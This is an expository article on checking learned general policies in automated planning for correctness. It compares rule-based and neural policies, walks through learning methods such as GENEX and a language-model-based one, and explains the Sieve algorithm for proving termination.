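# Checking learned policies for correctness: rule-based and neural policies compared

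## What a general policy is and what makes it correct

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. A classical planner takes one problem, such as restacking a particular arrangement of blocks, and returns a list of actions for it. Generalized planning looks for a general policy, a single strategy that solves every problem of a given kind, however many objects each problem contains. Researchers now mostly learn such policies from a few small examples. Symbolic methods search for a short list of condition-and-effect rules, while deep learning methods train a neural network to choose the actions.

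Researchers who work on symbolic methods argue that rule-based policies can be trusted more than neural ones. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) list as a strength of symbolic methods that their policies "can be understood and shown to be correct", and they describe neural policies as opaque and say they tend to generalise less well. They also acknowledge that earlier symbolic methods could handle at most a few hundred states and features, while neural methods scale well and don't need a predefined set of features. Hofmann and Geffner (2024) draw a stronger contrast in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*. They write that learning alone doesn't guarantee correctness in either case, but that people can analyse rule-based policies and prove them correct one at a time, whereas neural policies "cannot be understood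 or shown to be correct".

The 2024 wording makes a stronger claim than the 2025 one, because even if nobody can read a network, it might still be possible to prove it correct. Whether either claim holds depends on what "correct" means, which planning researchers have defined exactly.

### Instances, states and dead ends

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a gripper moves blocks one at a time among towers on a table. The planning domain is the description that all Blocksworld problems share. It specifies the type of object (blocks), the relations (a block can be on another block, on the table, held by the gripper, or clear, meaning nothing is on it) and four actions, each with preconditions and effects. The gripper can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it onto one.

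An instance adds the set of blocks, their starting arrangement, and the goal. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. The goal is a list of facts, and any state that contains them all is a goal state. A transition is a pair of states where some action turns the first into the second.

In one Blocksworld instance, there are four blocks, with A on the table, B on A, C on B and D on C. The gripper is empty, and the goal is to clear A. The class of instances of interest, Q, contains every Blocksworld problem whose goal is to clear one named block. These problems can have any number of blocks in any arrangement, so Q is infinite.

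Blocksworld has no dead ends, which are reachable states from which the goal cannot be reached, because the gripper can undo anything it does. Spanner, the running example in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), does have dead ends. In Spanner, a man walks a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picking up spanners as he goes, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. If he walks past a spanner that he will need, he can no longer tighten all the nuts, so he is in a dead end. A reachable state that is neither a goal state nor a dead end is called alive.

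Q is hard to specify. In their conference tutorial *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, Geffner and Bonet (2026) point out that a domain description does not rule out impossible states, such as A on B, B on C and C on A, and that first-order logic is too weak to specify the intended states. PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, has no way to state which instances a policy should solve. Stein and colleagues note that this information is usually in the code of the program that generates the test problems. Any claim that a policy solves "all instances" therefore depends on someone supplying a description of Q.

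### When a policy solves a class

*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines a policy as the set of transitions, or moves, that it permits. In a given state, the policy may permit several moves, one, or none, and whoever follows it may take any permitted move. The paper uses transitions because the usual machine learning definition, a map from states to actions, does not carry over well when the actions change from instance to instance. For example, "unstack D from C" means nothing in an instance without a block D.

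A run of the policy starts in the initial state and takes only permitted moves. It is maximal if it continues forever or ends in a state where the policy permits no move. The policy solves an instance if every maximal run is finite and ends in a goal state, so if a run reaches a state where the policy permits two moves, both must lead to a goal state. The policy solves Q if it solves every instance in Q.

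The central theorem, as Bonet and Geffner (2025) state it, is that a policy solves Q if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic in every instance of Q.

A policy is closed if it permits some move in every alive state it can reach. A policy that permits no moves is safe and acyclic but not closed, so it never leaves the initial state. A policy is safe if it never reaches a dead end. In Spanner, a policy of always walking on is closed, and it cannot loop because the path is one-way, but the man arrives at the gate without a spanner, which is a dead end. A policy is acyclic if it permits no infinite run. A Blocksworld policy that permits every possible move is closed, and it is safe because Blocksworld has no dead ends, but the gripper may lift and replace the same block forever. Each of these policies fails exactly one condition, so none of the conditions is redundant.

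A policy that is closed, safe and acyclic is correct. Any maximal run has a last state because the policy is acyclic, and that state is not a dead end because the policy is safe. If the state were alive, the policy, being closed, would have another move, and the run would not be maximal. So the last state must be a goal. The three conditions are also necessary, because a run that halts in an alive state, enters a dead end or never finishes is a failure.

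The 2023 version of the theorem lists only two conditions, closed and acyclic. "Closed" is stricter there because it requires a move in every reachable non-goal state, including dead ends. Together the two conditions imply safety, because a policy that reached a dead end would have to keep moving among dead ends forever, which acyclicity forbids.

These conditions are simple, but they are hard to check because they must hold in every instance of Q. Acyclicity is the hardest, because it concerns whole runs, whereas one can test closedness and safety state by state.

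### Features and rules

A rule-based policy describes its permitted moves through features. A feature is a function that assigns a value to any state of any instance in the domain. Boolean features are true or false, and numerical features are whole numbers from zero up. Two features suffice for clearing block A: H, which is true when the gripper holds a block, and n, the number of blocks above A. Both are defined for any number of blocks. People can invent features by hand, but the learning programs build them mechanically from the domain's relations. For example, a grammar can use the relations "on" and "clear" to construct the set of blocks above the block named in the goal, and n is the size of that set.

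A rule has the form C → E. The condition C may require that a Boolean feature be true or false, or that a numerical feature be zero or positive. It cannot test for any other number, so no rule can apply only to towers of height seven. The effect E may make a Boolean true or false, increase or decrease a number by an unspecified amount, or use a question mark to allow any change to a feature. A transition is compatible with the rule if C holds before the move and the features change as E specifies. The policy permits a transition if it is compatible with at least one rule.

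By convention, a feature that E does not mention must keep its value. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) illustrates this with a truck on a grid that must fetch a package and bring it to a target cell. The rule "not carrying, and away from the package → distance to the package decreases" is meant to let the truck drive towards the package. But doing so usually changes the distance to the target as well, which the rule forbids because it does not mention that distance. Adding the target distance to E with a question mark permits these moves.

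For clearing block A, Bonet and Geffner give a policy of two rules:

- {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases}
- {H} → {not H}

The pick-up rule applies when the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A. It requires a move that fills the gripper and lowers n. The put-down rule applies when the gripper is full. It requires a move that empties the gripper and, because the rule does not mention n, leaves n unchanged, so the policy cannot put the block back above A. On the tower of three blocks above A, the policy runs as follows.

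| Moves so far | Arrangement | H | n | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D on C on B on A | false | 3 | pick up D |
| 1 | D in the gripper, C on B on A | true | 2 | put D on the table, not back on C |
| 2 | D on the table, C on B on A | false | 2 | pick up C, not D |
| 3 | C in the gripper, D on the table, B on A | true | 1 | put C on the table or on D, not on B |
| 4 | C out of the way, B on A | false | 1 | pick up B |
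| 5 | B in the gripper, A clear | true | 0 | goal reached |

After the third move, the policy allows two options, and both work. With k ≥ 1 blocks above A, the policy reaches the goal in 2k − 1 moves. The put-down rule then still lets the gripper set B aside, after which neither rule applies.

A small change to the put-down rule can make the policy run forever. If the rule becomes {H} → {not H, n?}, which allows any effect on n, the gripper may put D back on C, pick it up again, and keep repeating this. The new rules are still closed and safe in Blocksworld, but they are no longer acyclic. The form of the original two rules is enough to exclude an infinite run, whatever H and n stand for, and algorithms exist to test for this property.

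### Neural policies and the logic C2

A neural policy replaces the rules with a trained function. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) studies a version in which the function assigns each state a number V, and the policy permits a move to whichever neighbouring state has the lowest V. The paper gives a hand-written example for clearing a block and ending with an empty gripper: V = 2n + H, where H is 1 when true and 0 when false. Along the run in the table, V falls from 6 to 1, one unit per move, and reaches 0 once the gripper lets go of B. A reader can check this formula by hand, but a trained network computes V through layers of arithmetic on learned weights and comes with no such formula. The paper's network is a graph neural network (GNN), which passes messages between objects and so accepts an instance of any size.

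Both kinds of policy depend on what their features can express, and a fragment of logic called C2 sets a common bound. C2 is first-order logic restricted to two variables, plus counting phrases such as "there are at least five". It can express "x has at least five red neighbours", but it cannot, in general, link two objects through a third, since that takes a third variable. Standard GNNs can make only the distinctions that C2 can make, and Bonet and Geffner place the same limit on the feature grammars that symbolic methods commonly use. Grammars can add constructions from outside C2. The feature n needs one, because "above A, at any height" requires following the relation "on" through arbitrarily many steps, and Geffner and Bonet list that operation among the extensions beyond two-variable logic.

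### How far a check reaches

Checking a policy can mean very different things, depending on whether the check covers the training instances, every instance up to some size, or every instance in Q.

In symbolic learning, the check on training instances is automatic. Francès and colleagues prove that any policy their method returns solves the training instances, both from their initial states and from any other reachable state that is not a dead end. The theorem does not cover other instances. Researchers usually test the policy on larger problems as well, but a test covers only a sample of them. Bonet and Geffner learned a policy for a domain called Childsnack that solved all ten of its training instances but only 41.7 per cent of 120 larger ones. Their policy for full Blocksworld, trained on instances with ten blocks, had perfect coverage (the share of test instances solved) on 30 test instances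 with between 20 and 45 blocks. Strictly speaking, however, it was not closed, because it sometimes reached a state in which no single move was compatible with its rules, and a small search had to find a way to continue.

Checking that a policy works on every instance up to a given size proves it correct for those sizes, because there are only finitely many cases if we ignore the names of objects. The number of cases grows quickly, from 125 arrangements for four blocks, counting those with a block in the gripper, to about 105 million for ten. A computer can still check all of these, but the result doesn't show that the policy works for eleven blocks unless a further argument connects one size to the next.

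Showing that a policy solves all of Q requires reasoning that does not enumerate instances, such as an induction on the number of blocks. Sometimes part of this reasoning can be read off the policy. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduces the term "structurally" for a policy whose success one can verify from the form of its rules, without considering the instances in Q. Termination can often be shown this way. Closedness is harder to show. The two rules for block A do not guarantee that the gripper will always find somewhere to put a block; it does because the table in Blocksworld never fills up. Geffner and Bonet accordingly say that one can sometimes show that a learned policy solves all of Q, but that this is not guaranteed.

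### Understanding a policy and proving it correct

The phrase "understood and shown to be correct" joins two properties that can come apart.

A policy can be easy to understand and still wrong. Francès and colleagues give an earlier form of the rules for clearing a block, in which the put-down rule has the extra condition n > 0, and they state the goal as a clear block and an empty gripper. When the gripper lifts the last block, n is 0 and H is true, so neither rule applies, but the gripper is still full. The policy is therefore not closed for the stated goal. The later papers drop the extra condition. The error is easy to fix, but experts made it in an example with only two rules, and finding it depends more on checking the policy case by case against the definition of "closed" than on understanding the strategy.

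Writing a policy as rules also doesn't ensure that anyone can follow it. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones, Bonet and Geffner's program learned 50 rules over 15 features to solve eight instances with one stone on a seven-by-seven grid. Bonet and Geffner call the result highly overfit.

*ASNets* (2019), one of the works Bonet and Geffner cite for their claim, presents a neural network architecture for planning and acknowledges that its policies lack transparency. Its main policy for one domain has 7,634 parameters, and on a large problem the network also produces tens of thousands of internal values. The paper counts a policy as understood if a person can simulate it mentally and foresee where it will fail. It reports some success by that standard, because training that pushes most weights to zero yields networks small enough to run in one's head. Opacity thus depends partly on training.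 The paper does not attempt formal verification, but it suggests that the smaller networks would probably be easier to verify.

A general strategy can also be proved correct without much human understanding of the proof. Stein and colleagues had a large language model write strategies as programs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted checker tests every step of a proof, and then prove that each program solves every valid instance. The checker accepted proofs in 12 of 13 domains, including Blocksworld. In the other, Transport, the model found no proof, although the program solved every test problem they tried. The Blocksworld program and proof took about half an hour in total. The proof alone took 24 exchanges with the model, which wrote 42 definitions and lemmas for it. Nobody has to follow these lemmas to rely on the result, because the checker tests each step. People wrote the description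 of valid instances, and the model started from pseudocode strategies that earlier work had produced and the team had checked.

These programs are neither rule-based policies nor neural networks, so they do not settle the comparison. But they weaken the inference that if nobody can understand a policy, nobody can prove it correct. Ruling out proofs about neural policies would require an argument about the networks themselves.

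## How rule-based policies are learned and what learning guarantees

Learning programs produce most of the rule-based policies that researchers compare with neural ones. With one exception, the programs' guarantees about these policies cover only the training instances, a finite set of problems drawn from the class Q. To check whether a policy solves the rest of Q, researchers test it on larger instances or write a proof by hand.

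A learning program must choose which moves the policy should permit in the training instances and which features distinguish those moves from the rest. These choices depend on each other, because a set of good moves is useless if no available feature separates them from bad ones. Learning methods differ mainly in how they make these choices, which affects what they guarantee.

### Choosing moves and features together

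The 2021 method of Francès and colleagues makes both choices at once. It first builds a pool of candidate features with a grammar from description logic, a family of logics for describing sets of objects and the relations between them. The grammar starts with the planning domain's properties and relations, such as "clear" and "on", and adds a copy of each that refers to the goal instead of the current state. It combines these into larger expressions, such as the objects that lack a property or that stand in some relation to an object with a given property. The size of the set each expression describes is a feature. The grammar also generates distances, such as the number of steps from a truck to the nearest undelivered package.

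The grammar can generate infinitely many expressions, so the program keeps only those up to a complexity bound, where complexity is roughly the number of symbols in the expression. It also drops an expression if an earlier one picks out the same objects in every training state. The bound was 8 in eight of the nine domains and 9 in the other, and the resulting pools held between 188 and 1,896 features.

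Next, the program lists every reachable state of the training instances and every move between them. It then writes the learning task as a satisfiability problem, which consists of true-or-false variables and constraints on them, and a general-purpose solver looks for values that meet all the constraints. Each feature has a variable for whether the policy uses it, and each move has a variable for whether the policy permits it. Further variables assign a number to every state from which the goal is reachable. The main constraints are these:

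- At least one permitted move leaves every alive state.
- No permitted move leads into a dead end.
- Every permitted move leads to a state with a lower number.
- For every goal state and non-goal state, some selected feature distinguishes the two.
- If the policy permits one move but not another, some selected feature changes differently across the two moves.

The first three constraints make the policy closed, safe and acyclic in the training instances. The third rules out loops because a whole number can fall only finitely many times before it reaches zero. The last constraint ensures that rules can express the choice of moves. Suppose the gripper holds block D, and C is at the top of the tower above A. The policy should permit putting D on the table but not putting it back on C. Both moves empty the gripper, so H changes the same way in each. But n, the number of blocks above A, stays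 the same in the first move and rises in the second, so selecting n meets the constraint.

Once the solver succeeds, the program derives a rule from each permitted move. The rule's condition records which selected features are true or positive before the move, and its effect records how the move changes the selected features. Many moves give the same rule, so a policy can be short.

Usually, more than one policy fits the training instances. The program has the solver find the one whose features have the lowest total complexity, because simple policies should be more likely to work on other instances. Bonet and Geffner report that relaxing this preference in learners of this kind produces policies that generalise poorly.

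The method guarantees that any policy it returns solves the training instances, and that the solver will find such a policy if the pool contains the features for it. If the solver shows that the constraints cannot all hold, the pool lacks those features and the researcher knows to enlarge it. In the experiments, however, a state's number could be at most twice its shortest distance to the goal, so the search excluded policies that take longer detours.

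Francès and colleagues ran the method on nine domains with one to three training instances each. For clearing a block, one instance with five blocks was enough, and learning took six seconds. The resulting policy had three rules and used a third feature, whether A is clear, because H and n alone can't distinguish goal states from other states. H is true and n is 0 when the gripper has just lifted the last block off A, which is a goal state, and also when the gripper holds A itself, which is not a goal state because a held block does not count as clear in this domain.

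The policies also solved much larger test instances, including 100 Blocksworld problems with 10 to 30 blocks. But some policies depend on details of the domain. In Spanner, where a man collects single-use spanners along a one-way path, the learned policy has two rules. If there is something to pick up or tighten at the man's location, he must do that. Otherwise, he may take any action that leaves the counts of loose nuts and uncollected objects unchanged. Francès and colleagues point out that the second rule would fail if the domain had an action that does nothing, because the man could then stand still forever. A proof that this policy is correct would therefore hold only for the domain's exact list of actions.

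The main weakness of the method is the amount of computation it needs. The last constraint compares pairs of moves, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of moves. Delivery, in which a truck carries packages across a grid, took 51 minutes and more than 23 million constraints, although the grids were no larger than four by four. Each training instance also has to be small enough for the program to list all its states, but large enough that a policy can't succeed by exploiting its size.

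### Generalising from example plans

Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method separates the two choices. A classical planner solves some training instances, and the moves in its plans become the good moves. The program then only has to choose features, which Bonet and Geffner formulate as a hitting-set problem. In such a problem, one has a collection of sets and must pick a cheap group of items that includes at least one item from every set. Here the items are features, and the price of a feature is its complexity. There are three kinds of set:

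- for each good move, the features that change across it
- for each pair of a good and a bad move, the features that change differently across the two
- for each pair of a goal and a non-goal state, the features that distinguish them.

The tower of three blocks above A shows how this works. The plan picks up D, puts it on the table, does the same with C, and picks up B. These five moves pass through six states, and only the last is a goal, so there are five sets for the moves and five for the pairs of goal and non-goal states. There are no bad moves yet. H changes in every move, so it hits all five move sets. But H is true both in the goal state and when the gripper holds D or C, so it misses two of the pair sets. n is positive until the goal, where it is 0, so it hits all five pair sets, but it misses the sets for the two moves that put a block down. Together, H and n hit all ten sets.

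Written in terms of H and n, the five moves yield only two rules, because the three pick-ups look the same and so do the two put-downs:

- {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases}
- {H, n > 0} → {not H}

An optional last step tries to delete conditions from the rules. Deleting n > 0 from the put-down rule gives the two-rule policy from the first section. In the actual experiment, one seven-move plan was enough for the program to choose two features from a pool of 13,579 and return two rules.

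A greedy algorithm called GENEX chooses the features. At each step, it takes whatever hits the most remaining sets relative to its weight. It may add a feature only together with others that ensure, by the form of the rules, that the policy cannot run forever. The next section explains this condition, called stratification. Greedy selection doesn't always find the group of features with the lowest total weight, but Bonet and Geffner prove that GENEX finds a policy of the required form whenever the features in the pool can express one that permits all the good moves, excludes all the bad ones and distinguishes goals from non-goals. It does so in polynomial time, so the running time grows moderately with the size of the problem.

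Permitting the moves in a few plans is not the same as solving the instances. As Geffner and Bonet put it in their tutorial, a loop is impossible by design, but the policy may still get stuck or reach a dead end. A second program, the wrapper, repairs these failures in the following steps:

1. It calls GENEX with the moves from one training instance's plan and runs the resulting policy.
2. If the policy gets stuck in an alive state, the wrapper asks the planner for a move from that state and adds it to the good moves.
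3. If the policy reaches a dead end, the wrapper adds the last move to the bad moves.
4. After either repair, it calls GENEX again.
5. When the policy solves the chosen instance, the wrapper checks it on the whole training set. If the policy fails there, the wrapper starts again from a different instance or, later, from several at once.

The wrapper treats a state as a dead end if the planner finds no plan from it. The planner used in most domains misses some plans, so this test may label a harmless state as a dead end. In Spanner, for instance, that planner can only solve problems with a single nut, so Bonet and Geffner switched to another planner there. The test never labels a real dead end as harmless, because no planner can find a plan from one.

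Because the choices are separated, the wrapper may fail even when the pool contains a policy that solves every training instance, since the planner may supply plans that no simple set of rules can imitate. Bonet and Geffner prove a stronger result for an idealised version. If the good moves include one from every alive state and the bad moves include every move from an alive state into a dead end, any policy that GENEX returns solves the whole class. However, the theorem covers only finite classes, and collecting those moves would mean listing every state, which the method is designed to avoid.

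### Successes and failures on 34 domains

Bonet and Geffner tested the method on 34 domains, and it found a policy that solves the training set in 20. In 14 of these 20, it generalised from a single plan, sometimes with a few added moves. It handled pools of more than 260,000 features and training instances with millions of reachable states, but it processed very few of these states. For full Blocksworld with ten blocks, it used 129 states to learn 24 rules over seven features.

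Three of the 14 failures were timeouts after 12 hours. In the other 11 domains, the pool lacked a feature that the policy needed. The program detects this when a good move changes no feature in the pool, so no rule can describe the move as progress. These failures are informative because the program identifies the exact move it cannot describe. In Logistics, one of the 11 domains, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities. A policy has to recognise whether a package is in its destination city, which means linking the package to a location and the location to a city. Bonet and Geffner believe that in most of the 11 cases a higher complexity bound wouldn't help, because the missing features lie outside the logic that their grammar can express.

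One of the domains that timed out was a version of Blocksworld without a gripper. Francès and colleagues' program had found a one-rule policy for a similar version, in which the table counts as an object and the goal fixes the place of every block. Small differences in how people write a domain can evidently determine whether a method succeeds.

A policy can also solve its training set without generalising well. The overfit Sokoban policy has 50 rules and took 309 calls to GENEX and almost eight hours to learn. Its final set of good moves contained 94, about two per rule, so the policy is close to a list of memorised cases. By comparison, 19 good moves led to four rules in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms.

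Fourteen of the 20 policies were tested on larger instances, and 13 of them solved every instance. The exception was the eight-rule policy for Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. It had the 41.7 per cent coverage mentioned earlier.

The other 13 policies got full scores, but those for two versions of the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, sometimes got stuck and needed a small search to continue, as did the policy for full Blocksworld. These three policies are therefore not closed on the larger problems. Ten of the 14 policies never needed this help. The tests also leave out all four domains in which the wrapper had recorded bad moves during training: Sokoban, two versions of Spanner, and Barman, which is about mixing drinks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a policy that learned to avoid dead ends in small instances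 also avoids them in large ones.

### Letting a language model write the policy

Both methods choose features from a pool that the program builds in advance. The pool grows exponentially with the complexity bound, so it can't include complicated features. *Prompt, Prove, Patch* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) removes the pool. A language model, ChatGPT 5.5, writes the features and rules, and a separate program checks them. The grammar allows the model to chain relations together, as Logistics requires. Pool-based methods often leave out chaining because it makes the pool grow too fast.

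The model receives a short prompt, the definition of the grammar, and training and validation tasks for the domain. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid features that fit only particular sizes, such as separate features for one-step and two-step paths, when a general distance feature would work. The model starts with an empty policy and revises it after each check.

For every training task, the checker follows all the moves that the current policy permits and builds a graph of the states they reach. It accepts the policy on that task if every path is finite and ends in a goal state, which is a stricter test than running the policy once. If the check fails, the checker returns a counterexample, either a loop or a state where the policy is stuck.

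The checker doesn't look for dead ends separately, but it cannot accept a policy that reaches one. No path from a dead end leads to a goal, and the graph is finite, so any path the policy follows from there must eventually get stuck or loop. The failure reported to the model then comes later than the move that caused it, which may make the policy harder to repair.

Another tool suggests simple features that would distinguish the states in a counterexample, but the model almost always wrote its own, more complex features instead. Once a policy passes on the training tasks, the system runs it on larger validation tasks, following one permitted move at a time. If that fails, the model revises the policy and the checks start again.

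In easy domains, this process took one attempt. The Delivery policy has four rules, which amount to the following:

1. If the truck carries a package and is at the package's destination, unload it.
2. If the truck carries a package but is elsewhere, drive closer to the destination.
3. If the truck is empty and an undelivered package is at its location, load it.
4. If the truck is empty and no such package is there, drive closer to the nearest one.

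The policy learned in 2021 worked only when all packages had the same destination. This one lets every package have its own.

Drexler and colleagues used 15 domains, with 100 generated training tasks in each except Gripper, which had five. They removed a few tasks that a planner could not solve quickly. The checker accepted the final policy on every remaining training task in 14 domains. In the other domain, Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, it accepted the policy on 97 of 100 tasks after 329 iterations. The paper's abstract lists only Driverlog as an exception, because the policy there passed every training check but failed later tests. The detailed results show that the proof for Floortile was also incomplete.

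The Floortile policy nevertheless solved all 100 of its test tasks, which were larger, while two leading general-purpose planners solved none. These results are compatible because each test follows only one permitted path, while a proof has to cover every such path.

Across all domains, the policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 generated test tasks, and all 40 failures were in Driverlog. They also solved 440 of 449 tasks from past planning competitions. Of the nine failures, five were in Driverlog and four were in Satellite, where computing the features took too long on large tasks.

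The richer grammar clearly improved the results. The experiment included six domains, in the same or a similar form, on which Bonet and Geffner's method had failed, among them Logistics, Barman and Hiking. The new policy solved every generated test task in five of the six. Drexler and colleagues say that the names in a domain description might give the model hints, and they propose repeating the experiment with disguised names.

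This method guarantees less about the search than the earlier ones. If the solver of Francès and colleagues fails, the pool contains no suitable policy within the limits of the search, but the language model may fail even when a suitable policy exists. The checker also looks for loops only in the training tasks, so a policy that never loops there might loop in a larger instance.

The policies are also harder to read. The most complex feature, in Floortile, has a complexity of 100, and some features fill several lines. Each feature comes with a short English description, such as "blocks on the table", but the checker evaluates only the formula, so anyone who relies on the description has to confirm that it matches the formula.

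### What "solved" and "proved" refer to

These papers use strong words for results about finite sets. Bonet and Geffner define Q as a class of instances that may be infinite, but in their experiments Q is a training set, which had between 5 and 460 instances in the domains they solved. When they write that the learned policies "solve the entire class Q", they mean this finite set. Similarly, when Drexler and colleagues call a policy proven, they mean that the checker explored everything the policy can do in the training tasks. They say that such a proof doesn't guarantee success on other tasks.

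In the Driverlog domain, packages, trucks and drivers all have destinations, and drivers can walk or drive. The learned policy has 22 rules over 28 features. The checker proved the policy correct on all 100 training tasks. The policy also solved all 100 validation tasks, but only 60 of the 100 test tasks.

Drexler and colleagues traced the failure to the distance features, which measure the shortest distance between two sets of objects. Suppose only the drivers still have to reach their destinations, and one driver is at another's destination. The distance from the set of drivers to the set of destinations is then zero, although that driver is in the wrong place. The feature language cannot match each driver to their own destination. The training tasks had up to four drivers but at most seven locations, and the validation tasks had more locations but at most two drivers. Only the test tasks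 put three or four drivers on a large map, which may be why the earlier checks did not reveal the fault.

Proving that a policy works on an infinite class of instances requires an argument that covers all of them at once. Francès and colleagues give such arguments by hand for their learned policies in an appendix, though for Spanner, their only domain with dead ends, they offer an intuition rather than a full proof. Bonet and Geffner say manual analysis can establish correct generalisation, but they report tests for the larger instances in their experiments. Drexler and colleagues list proofs for task families of any size as future work.

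Such proofs probably become harder as the learned policies grow. The table compares the policies from the three methods. It counts a domain as solved if the policy passed on every training instance.

| Method | Domains solved in training | Training instances per solved domain | Feature complexity | Rules per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francès and colleagues | 9 | 1 to 3 | bound of 8 or 9 | 1 to 7 |
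| Bonet and Geffner | 20 of 34 | 5 to 460 | bound of 15 or 20 | 2 to 50 |
| Drexler and colleagues | 14 of 15 | 5 to 100 | up to 53 in solved domains, 100 in Floortile | 4 to 31 |

A person can check every case of a two-rule policy, as the first section did for clearing a block. Checking the Hiking policy of Drexler and colleagues the same way would mean working through 31 rules over 21 features, some with a complexity of around 40.

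One guarantee extends beyond the training instances without manual work. Bonet and Geffner's policies cannot run forever in any instance of the domain, whatever its size, because of how GENEX chooses features.

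## Proving that a rule-based policy cannot run forever

Acyclicity is a property of whole runs, but a program can often prove that a rule-based policy is acyclic in every instance at once by examining only the rules. The program doesn't need a description of Q, a list of states, or the meanings of the features.

### Why the rules can be enough

The argument relies on numerical features being whole numbers that cannot go below zero. If such a feature falls infinitely often during a run, it must also rise infinitely often. The reverse also holds, because an instance has only finitely many states, so each feature has a highest value in that instance.

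The two rules for clearing block A show how to use this fact: {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases} for picking up a block, and {H} → {not H} for putting it down. Each pick-up lowers n, and neither rule can raise it, so any run uses the pick-up rule only finitely often. After the last pick-up, every move must be a put-down. A put-down needs a full gripper and leaves it empty, so at most one more move is possible. Every run of this policy therefore ends.

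This argument does not depend on blocks, so the same rules would also stop if H meant that a lorry was loaded and n counted the parcels left in a warehouse.

The argument fails for the looping variant of the put-down rule, {H} → {not H, n?}, because a put-down may then raise n. The proof therefore depends on the convention that features a rule does not mention keep their values.

A policy is structurally terminating if the form of its rules guarantees that it stops. This property does not determine where the policy stops. Bonet (2022) points out in *Feature-based Generalized Policies and Guarantees* that one can establish acyclicity from the policy alone, but whether the policy always has a move depends on which states are reachable.

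### Changes of unknown size

The idea of tracking whether a number rises or falls, but not by how much, comes from qualitative numerical planning, which Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues introduced in *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2011). In this model, actions raise or lower non-negative variables by arbitrary amounts, and conditions can test only whether a variable is zero. Policy rules treat numerical features the same way.

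The variables in the model are real numbers, so they can keep decreasing forever without reaching zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, exclude such runs by requiring every change to be at least as large as some fixed positive number, unless the change brings the variable to zero. Whole-number features meet this requirement automatically, since they can't change by less than one.

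Their example of a loop inside another loop has two variables, X and Y, and the goal is X = 0. The policy is as follows:

- If X > 0 and Y = 0, lower X and raise Y.
- If X > 0 and Y > 0, lower Y.

Suppose X starts at 2 and Y at 1, and each decrease is by one. The policy lowers Y to 0, then lowers X to 1 and raises Y, perhaps to 7. After seven more steps Y is 0 again, and the policy lowers X to 0. The number of steps in a run cannot be predicted, because Y may rise by any amount. But every run is finite, because Y rises only when X falls, X never rises, and Y must eventually return to zero after each rise.

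The model is easier to analyse because it leaves out the exact amounts by which actions change variables. With exact amounts, a planning problem can encode any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a problem has a solution. Qualitative variables can't keep the exact counts that this encoding needs. A policy in this model depends only on which variables are zero, so there are finitely many policies, and an algorithm called Sieve can test whether each one terminates.

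### The Sieve algorithm

Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues devised Sieve for qualitative problems. Bonet and Geffner apply it directly to policy rules in their 2023 paper. It works in these steps:

1. Build a graph with one node for every combination of Boolean values. Each Boolean feature is true or false, and each numerical feature is zero or positive. Draw an edge between two nodes if some rule permits a move from the first to the second, and label it with the rule's effects.
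2. Find the graph's strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other. Any loop lies inside one component.
3. Look for a component and a numerical feature such that some edge in the component lowers the feature and no edge in the component can raise it. A question mark counts as a possible rise.
4. Remove the edges in that component that lower the feature, and return to step 2.
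5. Accept the policy if no loops remain. Reject it if loops remain but step 3 finds nothing to remove.

For clearing block A, the graph has four nodes. When the gripper is empty and n is positive, a pick-up leads to a node where the gripper is full and n is either positive or zero. If n is still positive, a put-down leads back to the first node, and these two nodes form the only loop. Pick-ups in this loop lower n and put-downs do not change it, so Sieve removes the pick-up edge. This leaves no loops, so Sieve accepts the policy.

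With n? in the put-down rule, a put-down can also lead from n = 0 back to n > 0. The component now has three nodes, and n still decreases on the pick-up edges. But the put-down edges are marked n?, meaning they may increase n, so Sieve cannot remove any edges and rejects the policy.

Delivery shows why the steps have to repeat. Here H means that the truck is carrying a package, p is the distance to the nearest package, t is the distance to the target cell, and u is the number of undelivered packages. Bonet and Geffner give this policy:

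- Drive to a package: {not H, p > 0} → {p decreases, t?}
- Load: {not H, p = 0} → {H}
- Drive to the target: {H, t > 0} → {t decreases}
- Unload: {H, t = 0, u > 0} → {not H, u decreases, p?}

Each delivery goes once round a large loop. At first, Sieve cannot use p or t to remove an edge, because p may rise when the truck unloads and t may rise when it drives to a package. But unloading lowers u and nothing raises it, so Sieve removes the unloading edges, which breaks the large loop. In the only loops left, the truck keeps driving. On the way to a package, p falls and nothing in the loop can raise it, and the same is true of t on the way to the target. Sieve removes these edges too and accepts the policy.

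Sieve never accepts a policy that has an infinite run. Suppose it did. From some point on, the run would use only edges that it uses infinitely often, and these all lie in one component. To accept the policy, Sieve must remove at least one of these edges, or a loop would remain. When it removes the first of them, the others are still in the graph, so some feature falls on the removed edge and can't rise on any of the others. That feature would fall infinitely often but rise only finitely often, which is impossible.

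In the qualitative model, Sieve also never rejects a policy that must terminate. If it rejects a policy, some component remains in which every feature that falls can also rise. Bonet and Geffner construct an infinite run through such a component by making each rise large enough to offset all the falls before the next one. A real domain may not allow rises that large, so a rejected policy may still terminate there.

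The order in which Sieve removes edges doesn't affect the outcome, as Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) note in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*. Sieve therefore never needs to undo a removal and try another.

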